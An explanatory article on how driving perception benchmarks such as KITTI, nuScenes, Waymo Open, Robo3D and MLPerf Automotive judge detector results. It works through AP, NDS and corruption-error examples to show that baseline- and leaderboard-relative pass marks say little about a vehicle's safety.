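# Baseline-relative and leaderboard-relative acceptance criteria in driving perception benchmarks, and what they show about safety

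## Perception benchmarks, acceptance criteria and safety cases

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a motion. A perception benchmark consists of public sensor recordings from real roads, the correct answers for those recordings, and a program that scores how closely a detector's output matches those answers. Research groups and companies run their detectors on the same recordings and publish the scores. Well-known benchmarks include KITTI (2012, from Karlsruhe), nuScenes (2019, from Boston and Singapore) and the Waymo Open Dataset (2019, from three areas of the United States). These benchmarks rank detectors by accuracy but rarely state what score would be accurate enough for driving, so readers have to work out what a good score implies about safety.

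### A car and a pedestrian

A car travelling at 50 km/h along a town street will reach a pedestrian crossing 40 m ahead in just under three seconds. Within that time, the perception system has to report the pedestrian, the planner (which uses perception output to set the vehicle's path) has to command a lower speed, and the brakes have to work.

Perception gives the planner a list of objects, with little information about each. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual form of an object as a box with a centre, length, width, height, heading and class, plus a speed in some datasets. The planner has no other information, so if the list contains no box for a pedestrian, it computes a path as if the pedestrian were not there.

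*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides uncertainty in perception into uncertainty about an object's existence, state and classification. In the example, the perception system might miss the pedestrian, underestimate her walking speed, or classify her as a cyclist. Most benchmark scores start from existence errors. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object that the detector leaves out. A false detection, also called a false positive or ghost, is a box that the detector reports where there is no real object.

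Both can hurt people. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, analysed the two hazards for SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. Braking for a ghost came out as slightly less severe, though possibly fatal, and barely controllable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. (A car without a driver loses the comfort in the case of the missed pedestrian too.)

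Such ratings depend on where and when the system operates. Engineers define those conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a driving system is meant to work. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept SMIRK's ODD very narrow. It covers only single-lane rural asphalt roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, so it excludes the town street described above.

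### Labels and the held-out test

Scoring a detector requires a record of what was on the road. Human annotators create it by drawing a box around each object in the recordings, such as a pedestrian, car or bicycle. For nuScenes, they labelled two frames per second. Detectors also learn from labels of this kind, and a detector with enough capacity can reproduce the labels it learned from and still fail on streets it was not trained on.

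Benchmark makers therefore divide the recordings into training, validation and test splits. Developers train the detector on the first and use the second to choose between versions of it. The final score comes from the test split, which should have played no role in either step. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) gives the nuScenes division as 700 training, 150 validation and 150 test scenes, each 20 seconds long. Safety engineers follow a similar rule. Borg and colleagues used AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. It requires separate verification data that has not influenced training in any way.

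### From boxes to a score

The scoring program first matches the detector's boxes to labelled objects by checking whether each box lies close enough to an object of the same class. One common measure of closeness is intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume that two boxes share divided by the total area or volume that they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

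If a pedestrian's labelled box is 0.6 m square seen from above, and the detector places a box of the same size 0.3 m too far to the left, the boxes share 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 m². Together they cover 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.54 m², so the IoU is one third. If the benchmark requires an IoU of 0.5, the pedestrian counts as missed, and the detector's box also counts as a false detection because it matches no label. The same 0.3 m error along the length of a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide gives an IoU of about 0.88.

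Partly because of this heavy penalty on small objects, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground. With a limit of 2 m, the misplaced pedestrian counts as detected.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are judged correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. The detector gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1, and its users choose the minimum confidence for accepting a box. With a lower minimum, the detector finds more pedestrians but also reports more that aren't there, so improving one ratio usually worsens the other.

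Suppose the test recordings contain five pedestrians and the detector outputs six pedestrian boxes. The table lists the boxes in order of confidence and shows both ratios recomputed after each box is added.

| Box | Confidence | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
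| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.50 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.40 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Average precision (AP) condenses the last two columns into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. The standard recipe, which *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) sets out, begins by filling in the dips: at each level of recall it takes the best precision available at that level or any higher one. Here that gives 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.75 up to 0.6, then 0.67 up to 0.8. Beyond 0.8 it gives zero, because the detector never finds the fifth pedestrian. So

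AP = 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67 ≈ 0.68.

Individual benchmarks vary the recipe a little, for instance in how many points of the curve they sample.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of the AP values over all object classes. A detector with an AP of 0.90 for cars and 0.68 for pedestrians has an mAP of 0.79 over the two classes, and so does a detector with those figures reversed. Caesar and colleagues found almost the same mAP for two real detectors: 30.5% for PointPillars, which uses lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and 30.4% for MonoDIS, which uses only cameras. However, PointPillars had an AP of 59.7% for pedestrians and 1.1% for bicycles, while MonoDIS had 37.0% and 24.5%.

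AP also averages over confidence thresholds, but engineers have to pick one threshold for the car to use. If they accept boxes above 0.6, the detector in the table finds three of the five pedestrians and reports one false detection. If they accept boxes above 0.3, it finds four and reports two false detections. The AP is 0.68 whichever threshold they pick, even though the pedestrian found only at the lower one may be 40 m ahead of the car.

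### Metric, matching threshold and acceptance criterion

In this example, AP is the metric. The IoU of 0.5 or the distance of 2 m is a matching threshold, which determines whether a box counts as detecting an object. Deciding whether 0.68 is good enough also requires an acceptance criterion, a rule for which results pass. Hoss and colleagues make the same distinction when they define a test. In their definition, the criterion is a statement about the system, and the metric expresses that statement as a quantity.

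The distinction is easy to lose because all three can appear as a percentage in the same sentence. Suppose that box 4 lies 1.5 m from its pedestrian. With a matching threshold of 2 m, the detector has an AP of 0.68. With a threshold of 1 m, box 4 becomes a false detection, its pedestrian becomes a miss, and AP drops to 0.50, although the detector is unchanged. The detector would therefore meet an acceptance criterion of "AP of at least 0.65" at 2 m but fail it at 1 m. The matching rule can also change rankings. When Caesar and colleagues switched from overlap to centre distance, MonoDIS moved ahead of both lidar detectors in their comparison on the bicycle class.

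A stricter matching threshold does not amount to a stricter safety requirement either. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, describes a detector that picks up only the rear end of a truck. The centre of the reported box can then be more than 2 m from the centre of the whole truck, so the scoring program records a miss and a false detection, even though the rear end is the part that the car behind must not hit. Hoss also points out that a correct match can be dangerous if the detector has the object's velocity wrong, and that a miss can be harmless if the object is far enough away.

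### Four kinds of acceptance criterion

Acceptance criteria differ in where the pass mark comes from. The table applies four kinds to the pedestrian detector, using invented numbers.

| Kind of criterion | What the detector must do to pass | Where the pass mark comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline-relative | Match or beat the AP of a named earlier detector, or stay within a set margin of it | The earlier detector's score |
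| Leaderboard-relative | Rank among the top three submitted detectors | Whatever the other entrants scored |
| Fixed, not derived from a hazard | Reach an AP of 0.70 | Judgement, custom or an earlier document |
| Safety-derived | Miss no more than a stated share of pedestrians within stopping distance | An argument that starts from a tolerable rate of harm |

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reviews how developers judge results on KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. It reports that acceptance is typically relative to a baseline, a leaderboard or a target set by the project. For driving simulators, it instead reports pass-or-fail rules for each scenario, based on outcomes such as collisions.

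A fixed threshold is not necessarily a safety requirement, though it looks more like one than a rank does. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) tests a monitor that rejects parts of an image when they look too unlike the training data. It requires the network to have at most 15% risk (a measure of misclassification among the pixels the monitor accepts) and at least 50% coverage (the share of pixels accepted). The paper calls these requirements "assumed", uses them to show how the method works, and says that a full perception system would face stricter ones. A reader who saw the 15% figure without this context could easily mistake it for a finding about safe driving.

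SMIRK's pass marks have mixed origins. The pedestrian component must reach an accuracy of 93% within 80 m and may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and tests of their own system confirmed that it was workable. They modelled the 7% limit on an earlier paper. The component must also recognise a pedestrian once the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds, and the team checked that time against braking distances at several speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels about 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m in the requirements. The required detection distance is therefore linked to the physics of stopping a car, but the published reasons for the permitted miss rate do not relate it to a rate of injury. By the definitions in the table, the 7% is a fixed threshold not derived from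 a hazard, even though it appears in a safety document.

### What a pass is for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Evidence is any record that supports one of the argument's claims, such as a test result, a hazard analysis or a log of how a team produced its data. Verification checks that the system meets its written requirements, whereas validation checks that a system which meets them is safe enough in its ODD, including in situations that the requirements leave out.

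SMIRK's safety case rests on 34 separate items of evidence, even though it covers a single component in an almost empty simulated countryside. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes a safety case structure in which the top claim is that the vehicle can operate in its ODD without unreasonable risk. The main support for this claim is that the vehicle satisfies risk acceptance criteria, which limit the harm that the whole vehicle may cause. These criteria are easy to confuse with the acceptance criterion for a detector's test score. An AP of 0.68 doesn't show whether the vehicle meets a limit on harm, because harm also depends on how the planner reacts to each error, the brakes, the car's speed and how many times a day somebody steps into the road.

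The pedestrian detector could pass by beating last year's detector, coming second on a leaderboard, scoring above a fixed threshold of 0.70, or keeping its misses below a limit derived from a tolerable number of injuries. What could we conclude from each kind of pass about the safety of the person crossing 40 m ahead?

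## How results are judged in the main driving benchmarks

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm published their survey in November 2025 and have since revised it. It includes a table of how developers accept results, with a row for each dataset or simulator. Only the KITTI row includes a baseline, a leaderboard and a project target. For nuScenes, developers typically compare results with a baseline or their own programme's targets. For Waymo, they make similar comparisons and also check how well a detector carries over to other subsets of the data. DAIR-V2X combines data from cameras and lidar on vehicles and at urban intersections. Developers using it compare results with a baseline separately for each test condition, for instance with and without a time lag between the vehicle and intersection sensors.

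These descriptions are Abbaspour and colleagues' reading of the field. They do not count how many papers or projects judged results in each way, so the number of exceptions to "typically" is unknown. Their table also allows for fixed project targets, such as an mAP of 0.60, in the rows for KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. They do not say where such targets come from. Some could be based on a hazard analysis, others on the team's results from the previous year. Their summary of the table omits these targets and describes benchmark thresholds only as relative to a baseline or leaderboard.

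The published rules of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo show how much of this description holds.

### KITTI

Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun (2012), in *Are we ready for autonomous driving?*, presented KITTI as a harder test. They found that methods that ranked high on Middlebury, an established dataset, performed below average when tested outside the laboratory. They considered the lack of demanding benchmarks one of the main reasons robots still rarely used visual recognition. Entrants run their detector on the test images and upload its output to a server, which scores it against withheld labels.

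KITTI's benchmark for camera images has 7,481 training and 7,518 test images and ranks detectors by average precision (AP), according to *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* on cvlibs, the website that hosts KITTI. To count as a match, a detector's box must overlap a labelled car by at least 70%, or a labelled pedestrian or cyclist by at least 50%. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation* lists companion benchmarks that measure the overlap between boxes in three dimensions or between boxes seen from above.

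KITTI's organisers sort the labelled objects into easy, moderate and hard levels, and rank detectors only by their results at the moderate level. At that level, an object is at least 25 pixels tall in the image, at most partly hidden, and at most 30% cut off by the image border. If a parked van hides a pedestrian enough to make her difficult to see, she belongs to the hard level, and a detector that misses her keeps its rank. The organisers publish the hard results for reference only, because people failed to recognise about 2% of the labelled boxes at that level, which caps recall at 98%.

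Runtime does not affect the rank either, although the results table lists it. Most reported runtimes are a small fraction of a second, but the entry called "focal" lists 100 seconds, which may be a placeholder. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 1.4 km in that time.

The organisers have changed the scoring recipe over the years. In April 2017 they corrected an error that had wrongly counted some small boxes as false detections. In October 2019 they began to sample the precision-recall curve at 40 levels of recall instead of 11. The second change would affect the six-box pedestrian detector from the earlier example. Sampled at 11 levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), its curve gives an AP of

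(5 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.67 + 2 × 0) / 11 ≈ 0.71.

Sampled at 40 levels (0.025, 0.05 and so on up to 1), the same curve gives

(16 × 1.00 + 8 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.67 + 8 × 0) / 40 ≈ 0.68.

A project with a fixed threshold of 0.70 would have accepted this detector in September 2019 and rejected it in November, even though its predicted boxes were the same. A change in scoring affects a ranking less, since the organisers can rescore every entry in the same way. They also keep the earlier leaderboards online.

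KITTI's leaderboard serves researchers who are publishing new methods. The organisers accept only submissions with significant novelty that lead to a peer-reviewed paper, and they regularly delete entries that are still anonymous or without a paper after six months. Anyone who has made a minor change to an existing detector has to test it on part of the training data instead. A supplier that had only tuned a published detector to a new camera therefore could not use the leaderboard to get an independent score.

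These rules do not set an AP at which a detector would be good enough to drive with. A high rank does not imply a high score, either. KITTI-360, a later benchmark on the same site, scores three-dimensional boxes at two matching thresholds and ranks detectors by the stricter one, according to cvlibs' *Semanic Scene Understanding*. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, PBEV+SeaBird, a 2024 entry, has an AP of 4.64 out of 100 and ranks above BoxNet, with 4.08, and VoteNet, with 3.40. At the looser threshold of 0.25, VoteNet scores higher than BoxNet, 30.61 to 23.59.

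### The nuScenes Detection Score

A nuScenes entrant has to detect ten classes of object and report each object's box, velocity and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). Caesar and colleagues apply their centre-distance rule at limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and average the AP over limits and classes. Under KITTI's overlap rule, the detectors they compared all scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so that rule could not rank them on those classes.

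For the boxes that match an object within 2 m, they also measure five errors. These are the distance between the centres in metres, the mismatch in size (1 minus the IoU after aligning the two boxes), the difference in heading in radians, the difference in velocity in metres per second, and the share of wrong attributes. They average each error over the classes. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) then combines mAP with the five averages:

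NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum converts each of the five errors to a score between 0 and 1, and any error of 1 or more scores 0. Half of the NDS therefore depends on finding objects and half on describing the found objects correctly.

Two detectors can reach the same NDS with different faults, as these invented figures show.

| | mAP | Position (m) | Size | Heading (rad) | Velocity (m/s) | Attributes | NDS |
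|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Detector B | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Detector A's errors average 0.30, so its mean quality is 0.70 and its NDS is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65. Detector B has a mean quality of 0.64, so its NDS is 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.65, and a leaderboard would show the two detectors as equal. B is better at finding objects, but its velocity error is nearly twice A's. If a pedestrian is just under three seconds ahead of the car and a planner extrapolates her movement over that time, A's velocity error puts her predicted position off by about 1 m, and B's by almost 2 m. This difference could determine whether the planner expects her to be in the car's lane.

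Under the formula, one metre of position error lowers the score as much as 1 m/s of velocity error, one radian (about 57 degrees) of heading error, or a 0.20 drop in mAP. Caesar and colleagues give half the weight to detection and half to the quality of the detected boxes, but do not relate these weights to the harm each kind of error might cause.

In the results that Caesar and colleagues published, three camera-only detectors had velocity errors of 1.31, 1.55 and 1.73 m/s. Because of the cap at 1, all three scored zero for velocity, and the worst could have cut its error to 1.31 m/s without raising its score. MonoDIS, the detector with an error of 1.55 m/s, nearly tied with the lidar detector PointPillars on mAP, but its NDS was 38.4% against 45.3% for PointPillars. Nearly all of that 6.9-point gap comes from the velocity term, where PointPillars had an error of only 0.32 m/s. PointPillars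 also gained 2.2 points over MonoDIS for more accurate positions, but MonoDIS gained 2.4 points over PointPillars for more accurate attributes.

Caesar and colleagues considered the scheme used by ApolloScape, a Chinese driving dataset, which sets separate thresholds for each type of error, 30 in total. They rejected it as "complex, arbitrary and unintuitive" and used a single number instead, the nuScenes detection score (NDS). The 30 thresholds were part of the scoring procedure, not requirements for how accurate a car's perception must be. The main text of the nuScenes paper does not discuss such requirements or describe any NDS as sufficient.

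The nuScenes paper instead measures progress from its baselines. Caesar and colleagues trained the lidar detector PointPillars (45.3% NDS) and the camera detector OFT (21.2% NDS) as starting points for others. In the 2019 challenge, the best lidar entry, from Megvii, reached 63.3%, and the best camera entry was MonoDIS. Caesar and colleagues report these results as improvements of 40% and 81% over the earlier state of the art. Abbaspour and colleagues' description of nuScenes fits this well, except that their row omits the 2019 challenge's leaderboard.

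In tracking, where a system has to follow each object over time, different systems did best on the ranking score and on a measure more closely tied to safety. Caesar and colleagues introduced a measure of the longest gap in which a tracker loses an object, because a car can tolerate several short interruptions more easily than one that lasts for seconds. The main tracking score, which determines the ranking, does not include it. Of the three detectors they used as a basis for tracking, Megvii's had by far the highest main score (17.9%, against 4.5% for MonoDIS and 3.5% for PointPillars), but MonoDIS had the shortest gaps.

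Different scoring rules can split a research field. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image Based 3D Object Detection* (2023) observes that separate research communities were forming around KITTI and nuScenes, and that detectors at the top of KITTI's 3D leaderboard struggled to do well on nuScenes. The paper applied each benchmark's metric to the other's data and concluded that the choice of metric was the main cause. A claim that a detector is "among the best" is therefore meaningful only if it names the benchmark.

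### Waymo Open and DAIR-V2X

Waymo's rules resemble KITTI's but use a different score. Its *3D Detection* challenge ranks entrants by a version of mAP in which a match counts for less if the detector gets the object's heading wrong. The score is averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, with a required overlap of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for the other two. *2D Detection*, the camera-only challenge, ranks entrants by plain mAP.

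Unlike KITTI, Waymo includes harder objects in the ranking score. These are objects with one to five lidar points and others that annotators marked as difficult. Waymo excludes objects with no lidar points, so a detector is not penalized for missing a pedestrian the lidar did not register. Waymo can also break down results by distance (under 35 m, 35 to 50 m, and beyond). This would help someone who needs to know how well a detector finds pedestrians at 40 m, but the ranking is based on the overall score.

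To keep the comparison fair, Waymo also limits entrants to three test submissions in 30 days and requires detectors to use only sensor data available by the moment being judged, as they would have to on the road. Waymo links to an open-source baseline model for reference. Entrants can compare their scores with the baseline and with each other, but they cannot pass or fail because Waymo sets no minimum score.

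The survey describes the DAIR-V2X task as cooperative detection, in which a vehicle combines its own view with that of roadside sensors. Roadside data may arrive late, after the objects have moved. A result with perfectly synchronised data is therefore weak evidence of how well a system performs with a delay, which is why developers choose a baseline for each condition. The survey mentions no project-defined targets for this dataset.

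| Benchmark | Score that decides the rank | What counts as a match | Acceptance according to Abbaspour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (camera images) | AP on moderately difficult objects | Overlap of 70% (cars) or 50% (pedestrians, cyclists) | Baseline, leaderboard or project target |
| nuScenes | NDS | Centre distance up to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m | Baseline or programme-defined target |
| Waymo Open (3D) | mAP weighted by heading, harder objects included | Overlap of 0.7 (vehicles) or 0.5 (pedestrians, cyclists) | Baseline or target |

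The survey is right that these benchmarks have no pass mark. Its rows are less reliable on leaderboards. They mention one only for KITTI, but Waymo's rules also center on a leaderboard.

### Errors as a percentage of a baseline's errors

On a leaderboard, the baseline is one entry among many, but some benchmarks for bad weather and sensor faults build a baseline into the unit of measurement. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulated eight kinds of degradation in lidar data from KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, each at three levels of severity: fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing laser beams, interference from other lidars, incomplete echoes from dark objects, and a change to a different sensor. It tested 34 models, including detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and segmentation models, which assign a class to every lidar point.

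Their main measure is the corruption error. For one type of degradation, it is

corruption error = Σ (1 − accuracy of the model) / Σ (1 − accuracy of the baseline),

where both sums run over the three levels of severity. Accuracy means whatever the original benchmark uses, such as AP or NDS. The mean over the eight types gives the final score. Kong and colleagues took a model called CenterPoint as the baseline for detectors and one called MinkUNet for segmentation. They express the result as a percentage, so the baseline always scores 100, and lower is better.

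Corruption error alone doesn't show how accurate a model is. Suppose the baseline's accuracy in light, moderate and heavy fog is 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, so its errors add up to 1.5. A new model with accuracies of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 has errors that add up to 1.2, which gives a corruption error of 1.2 / 1.5 = 80%. If the fog were so dense that the baseline's accuracy was 0.10 at every level and the new model's was 0.28, the errors would add up to 2.7 and 2.16, and the corruption error would again be 80%. The new model's average accuracy is 0.60 in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

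Kong and colleagues sensibly divide by the baseline's result, because heavy snow is harder than light rain and the ratio makes results comparable across conditions. But whether a model counts as "more robust than the baseline" then also depends on how well the baseline performs on each dataset. Their detector results show how much this can change the verdict.

| Detector | Mean corruption error, KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo |
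|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (baseline) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SECOND | 95.9 | 97.5 | 121.4 |
| PointPillars | 110.7 | 102.9 | 127.5 |
| PV-RCNN | 90.0 | not tested | 104.9 |

SECOND and PV-RCNN beat the baseline on KITTI but lose to it on Waymo. A rule that accepts any detector scoring below 100 would therefore pass both on KITTI and fail both on Waymo.

The average over eight types of degradation has a similar weakness, because it can hide large differences between them. On KITTI recordings with a label for every point, the segmentation model 2DPASS scored 106.1 overall, slightly worse than the baseline. It made far fewer errors than the baseline under motion blur, where it scored 62.9, and far more under interference from other lidars, where it scored 171.7.

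Kong and colleagues add a second measure, the resilience rate, which divides a model's accuracy on degraded data by its own accuracy on clean data. This removes the outside baseline, but a poor model can score higher than a better one. A model that falls from 0.40 to 0.36 retains 90% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 0.80 to 0.64 retains 80% but is still much more accurate. Neither measure includes a threshold at which a car should stop driving in fog.

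### Anomalies on the road

A detector learns a fixed set of classes, but roads sometimes contain things outside them, such as lost cargo or an animal. Anomaly-segmentation benchmarks test whether a system marks the parts of an image that show something unfamiliar. Some use real anomalies, some paste them into ordinary recordings, and some are fully synthetic. In their table, Abbaspour and colleagues include a survey of such datasets and describe the thresholds as typically driven by risk, for example by the trade-off with false alarms, rather than as dataset-wide limits.

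The trade-off resembles the one between precision and recall, except that the user sets a limit on how strange part of an image may look before the system raises an alarm. At ten images per second, false alarms in 1% of images average one every ten seconds. A driver might accept a false-alarm rate for a warning light that would be intolerable if each alarm triggered the brakes. The right limit depends on what the vehicle does with the alarm, so it cannot be determined from a dataset of images.

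The survey's row contains no argument that starts from a tolerable rate of harm, although "driven by risk" sounds closer to a safety-derived threshold than "relative to a baseline" does.

### MLPerf Automotive

MLPerf Automotive has a pass mark for accuracy. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025) describes the benchmark as a test of how fast automotive computers run perception models. The industry consortium MLCommons developed it with the Autonomous Vehicle Computing Consortium. All entrants in the main division run the same trained models, and the result of interest is the delay before a model returns its output.

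The accuracy rule exists because a model can be made to run faster in ways that reduce its accuracy. A standard method is quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. To limit the loss, Shojaei and colleagues require each submission to retain a set percentage of the accuracy of the reference model, which computes with 32-bit numbers. The minimum is 99% for BEVFormer-tiny, which detects objects in three dimensions from six camera images, and 99.9% for the detector SSD and the segmentation model DeepLabv3+.

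The 99.9% accuracy target is a baseline-relative criterion with a margin, although it could easily be mistaken for an absolute figure. The team tried several versions of SSD, and the best had an mAP of 0.7141. With that version as the reference, a submission passes at 0.999 × 0.7141 ≈ 0.713. If the team had stopped at its first version, which had an mAP of 0.6483, a submission would have passed at about 0.648 under the same 99.9% rule. The team stopped improving the model when its accuracy was representative of what deployed models can achieve on the dataset, since a speed test does not need the best possible detector.

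Shojaei and colleagues write that too large a drop in accuracy would be unsafe in a real system, but the two percentages come from what engineers can achieve without retraining a model. Published results for BEVFormer at reduced precision lay between 99% and 99.9% of the full-precision accuracy, so a 99.9% requirement would have ruled that method out. The loss is usually smaller for older kinds of network, such as SSD and DeepLabv3+. A pass therefore shows that a chip preserves nearly all of the reference model's accuracy. The benchmark does not test whether the reference model is adequate for driving.

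Shojaei and colleagues chose the time limits in a similar way. In one test, images arrive at a constant rate. They set this rate at 12 per second for BEVFormer, to match the camera rate in nuScenes, and at 15 for the other two models, because they considered 15 achievable. For later rounds, they plan accuracy measures that are more relevant to safety, such as accuracy on rare or difficult objects.

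### Passing by keeping clear

CARLA and LGSVL, the two simulators in the survey's table, let a complete driving system act in an artificial world. The pass-or-fail rules for each scenario can cover collisions, broken traffic rules and completed routes. In a scenario with a pedestrian on a crossing, the requirement might be that the car does not touch her. The result then depends on whether the car stops in time, regardless of its AP or any misplaced bounding boxes.

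The drawback is that perception is no longer scored separately. A system with a poor detector can score well because its planner is cautious, and one with a good detector can score badly because its planner is poor. The benchmark's designers also choose the scenarios, and passing all of them does not show how often those situations occur on real roads.

*BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) judges one model in both ways. The model takes two seconds of video from one front camera and proposes six paths for the next 6.4 seconds. It combines perception and planning, without producing a list of objects in between. The first half of the evaluation compares its accuracy with that of earlier models. When the model is also given the car's speed and recent movement, the nearest of its six paths is on average 0.95 m from the path a human driver took, across five datasets. The average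 is 1.69 m for Alpamayo 2 Super, which is 34 times as large and uses six cameras. Almost all of the advantage comes from camera arrangements that neither model had trained on. On the one arrangement both had trained on, the averages are 0.93 m and 0.96 m.

Goldshmidt and colleagues point out that a planner may imitate the recorded drivers well and still be unable to avoid a crash, because those drivers were nearly always driving safely through ordinary traffic. They therefore built two tests out of imminent collisions.

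The first test recreates 356 situations in CARLA from a protocol of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. Each one starts the system at the last moment when braking at 6 m/s² would still prevent the collision. For a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary pedestrian, that is about 16 m away. The second test uses 100 real collisions and near-misses from dashcam recordings, and a planned path fails if it brings the car within 0.3 m of another road user, strays more than 2.5 m sideways from the recorded path, or requires braking harder than 8.8 m/s².

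A system that always brakes would score well on such tests, so each situation has a twin without the hazard. In the twin, the system fails if its braking averages more than 3.5 m/s² over half a second or if it swerves more than 2.5 m. To pass the pair, it has to avoid the collision in one version and drive on normally in the other. Eighty-nine of the dashcam incidents had footage suitable for a twin.

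| System | Euro NCAP pairs passed | Dashcam pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Always brakes at 6 m/s² | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 5.8% | 18.2% |
| BADAS-3.0, imitating the driver | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| BADAS-3.0, with safety selector | 15.4% | 39.3% |
| Recorded driver | not applicable | 44.9% |

The two rows for BADAS-3.0 are the most instructive. Both use the same six proposed paths. In the first, the system follows the path it rates as closest to what a driver would do. In the second, an added selector, which Goldshmidt and colleagues trained to favour collision-free paths, makes the choice. The selector nearly doubles the pass rate on the dashcam pairs and triples it on the Euro NCAP pairs. It makes the results on the accuracy benchmarks very slightly worse, with the chosen path lying 2.73 m from the driver's on average, compared with 2.71 m without the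 selector. A comparison by accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the version without the selector, which collides more often.

There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. The team that built the model also designed the tests. In the dashcam test, every planner had only one camera, which suits BADAS-3.0 but puts the Alpamayo models at a disadvantage because they were built for four or six. The other road users follow recorded or scripted paths and do not react to the car. The recorded driver's 44.9% does not measure ordinary human driving, because the recordings are of selected incidents, many of which ended in a crash.

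Each pair has a fixed pass mark based on physical clearance rather than agreement with labels, but Goldshmidt and colleagues set no overall share of pairs that a planner must pass. They claim that BADAS-3.0 passes more pairs than any other published planner they tested. With one front camera, it still fails 301 of the 356 Euro NCAP pairs.

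## Why benchmarks compare systems instead of setting pass marks

Designers could add a pass mark to a benchmark with one line on its website. There are several possible explanations for why they don't, and some are more convincing than others.

### Benchmarks as research tools

The simplest explanation is that benchmarks are designed to rank algorithms. Hoss and colleagues searched the literature on perception testing up to late 2020 and found that this is typically the aim, and that benchmarking usually doesn't involve deciding whether a detector meets safety-relevant criteria. The usual test criterion is that a new algorithm should rank above earlier ones. The publishers of a benchmark choose the recordings, the labels and the metric, and their choices suit this aim. For instance, they typically look for recordings with many kinds of road user, and pay less attention to whether a perception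 error in those scenes would be dangerous.

Waymo (2025) says in the introduction to its licence, which covers only non-commercial use, that it released the data "to aid the research community". KITTI's leaderboard is likewise for researchers who have new methods to publish.

Such an aim made a pass mark unnecessary but did not rule one out. A team that wanted to add one, however, would have had little to copy. Hoss and colleagues also reviewed the safety standards of the time. Under UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, manufacturers must show that perception performs acceptably. Their evidence must include at least the rates of missed and false detections, but the standard does not prescribe how to run the tests. A United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping on motorways is more concrete. It requires a minimum field of view and describes scenarios for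 checking it, such as a pedestrian near the edge of that field. Hoss and colleagues concluded that the standards leave most perception testing to the manufacturer.

### What a dataset leaves open

A public dataset specifies the sensors on the car that made the recordings, but not the brakes, planner or top speed of the car that will later use the detector. Without that information, nobody can work out a tolerable error rate.

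Suppose a detector reports pedestrians reliably only once they are within 25 m. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the time until the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.9 + 12.1 = 19 m, so it stops in time. A car that takes a full second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 13.9 + 19.3 = 33 m and hits the pedestrian. If its operator limits the second car to 30 km/h, it stops in about 15 m, and the detector is adequate again. The detector's benchmark score is the same in all three cases.

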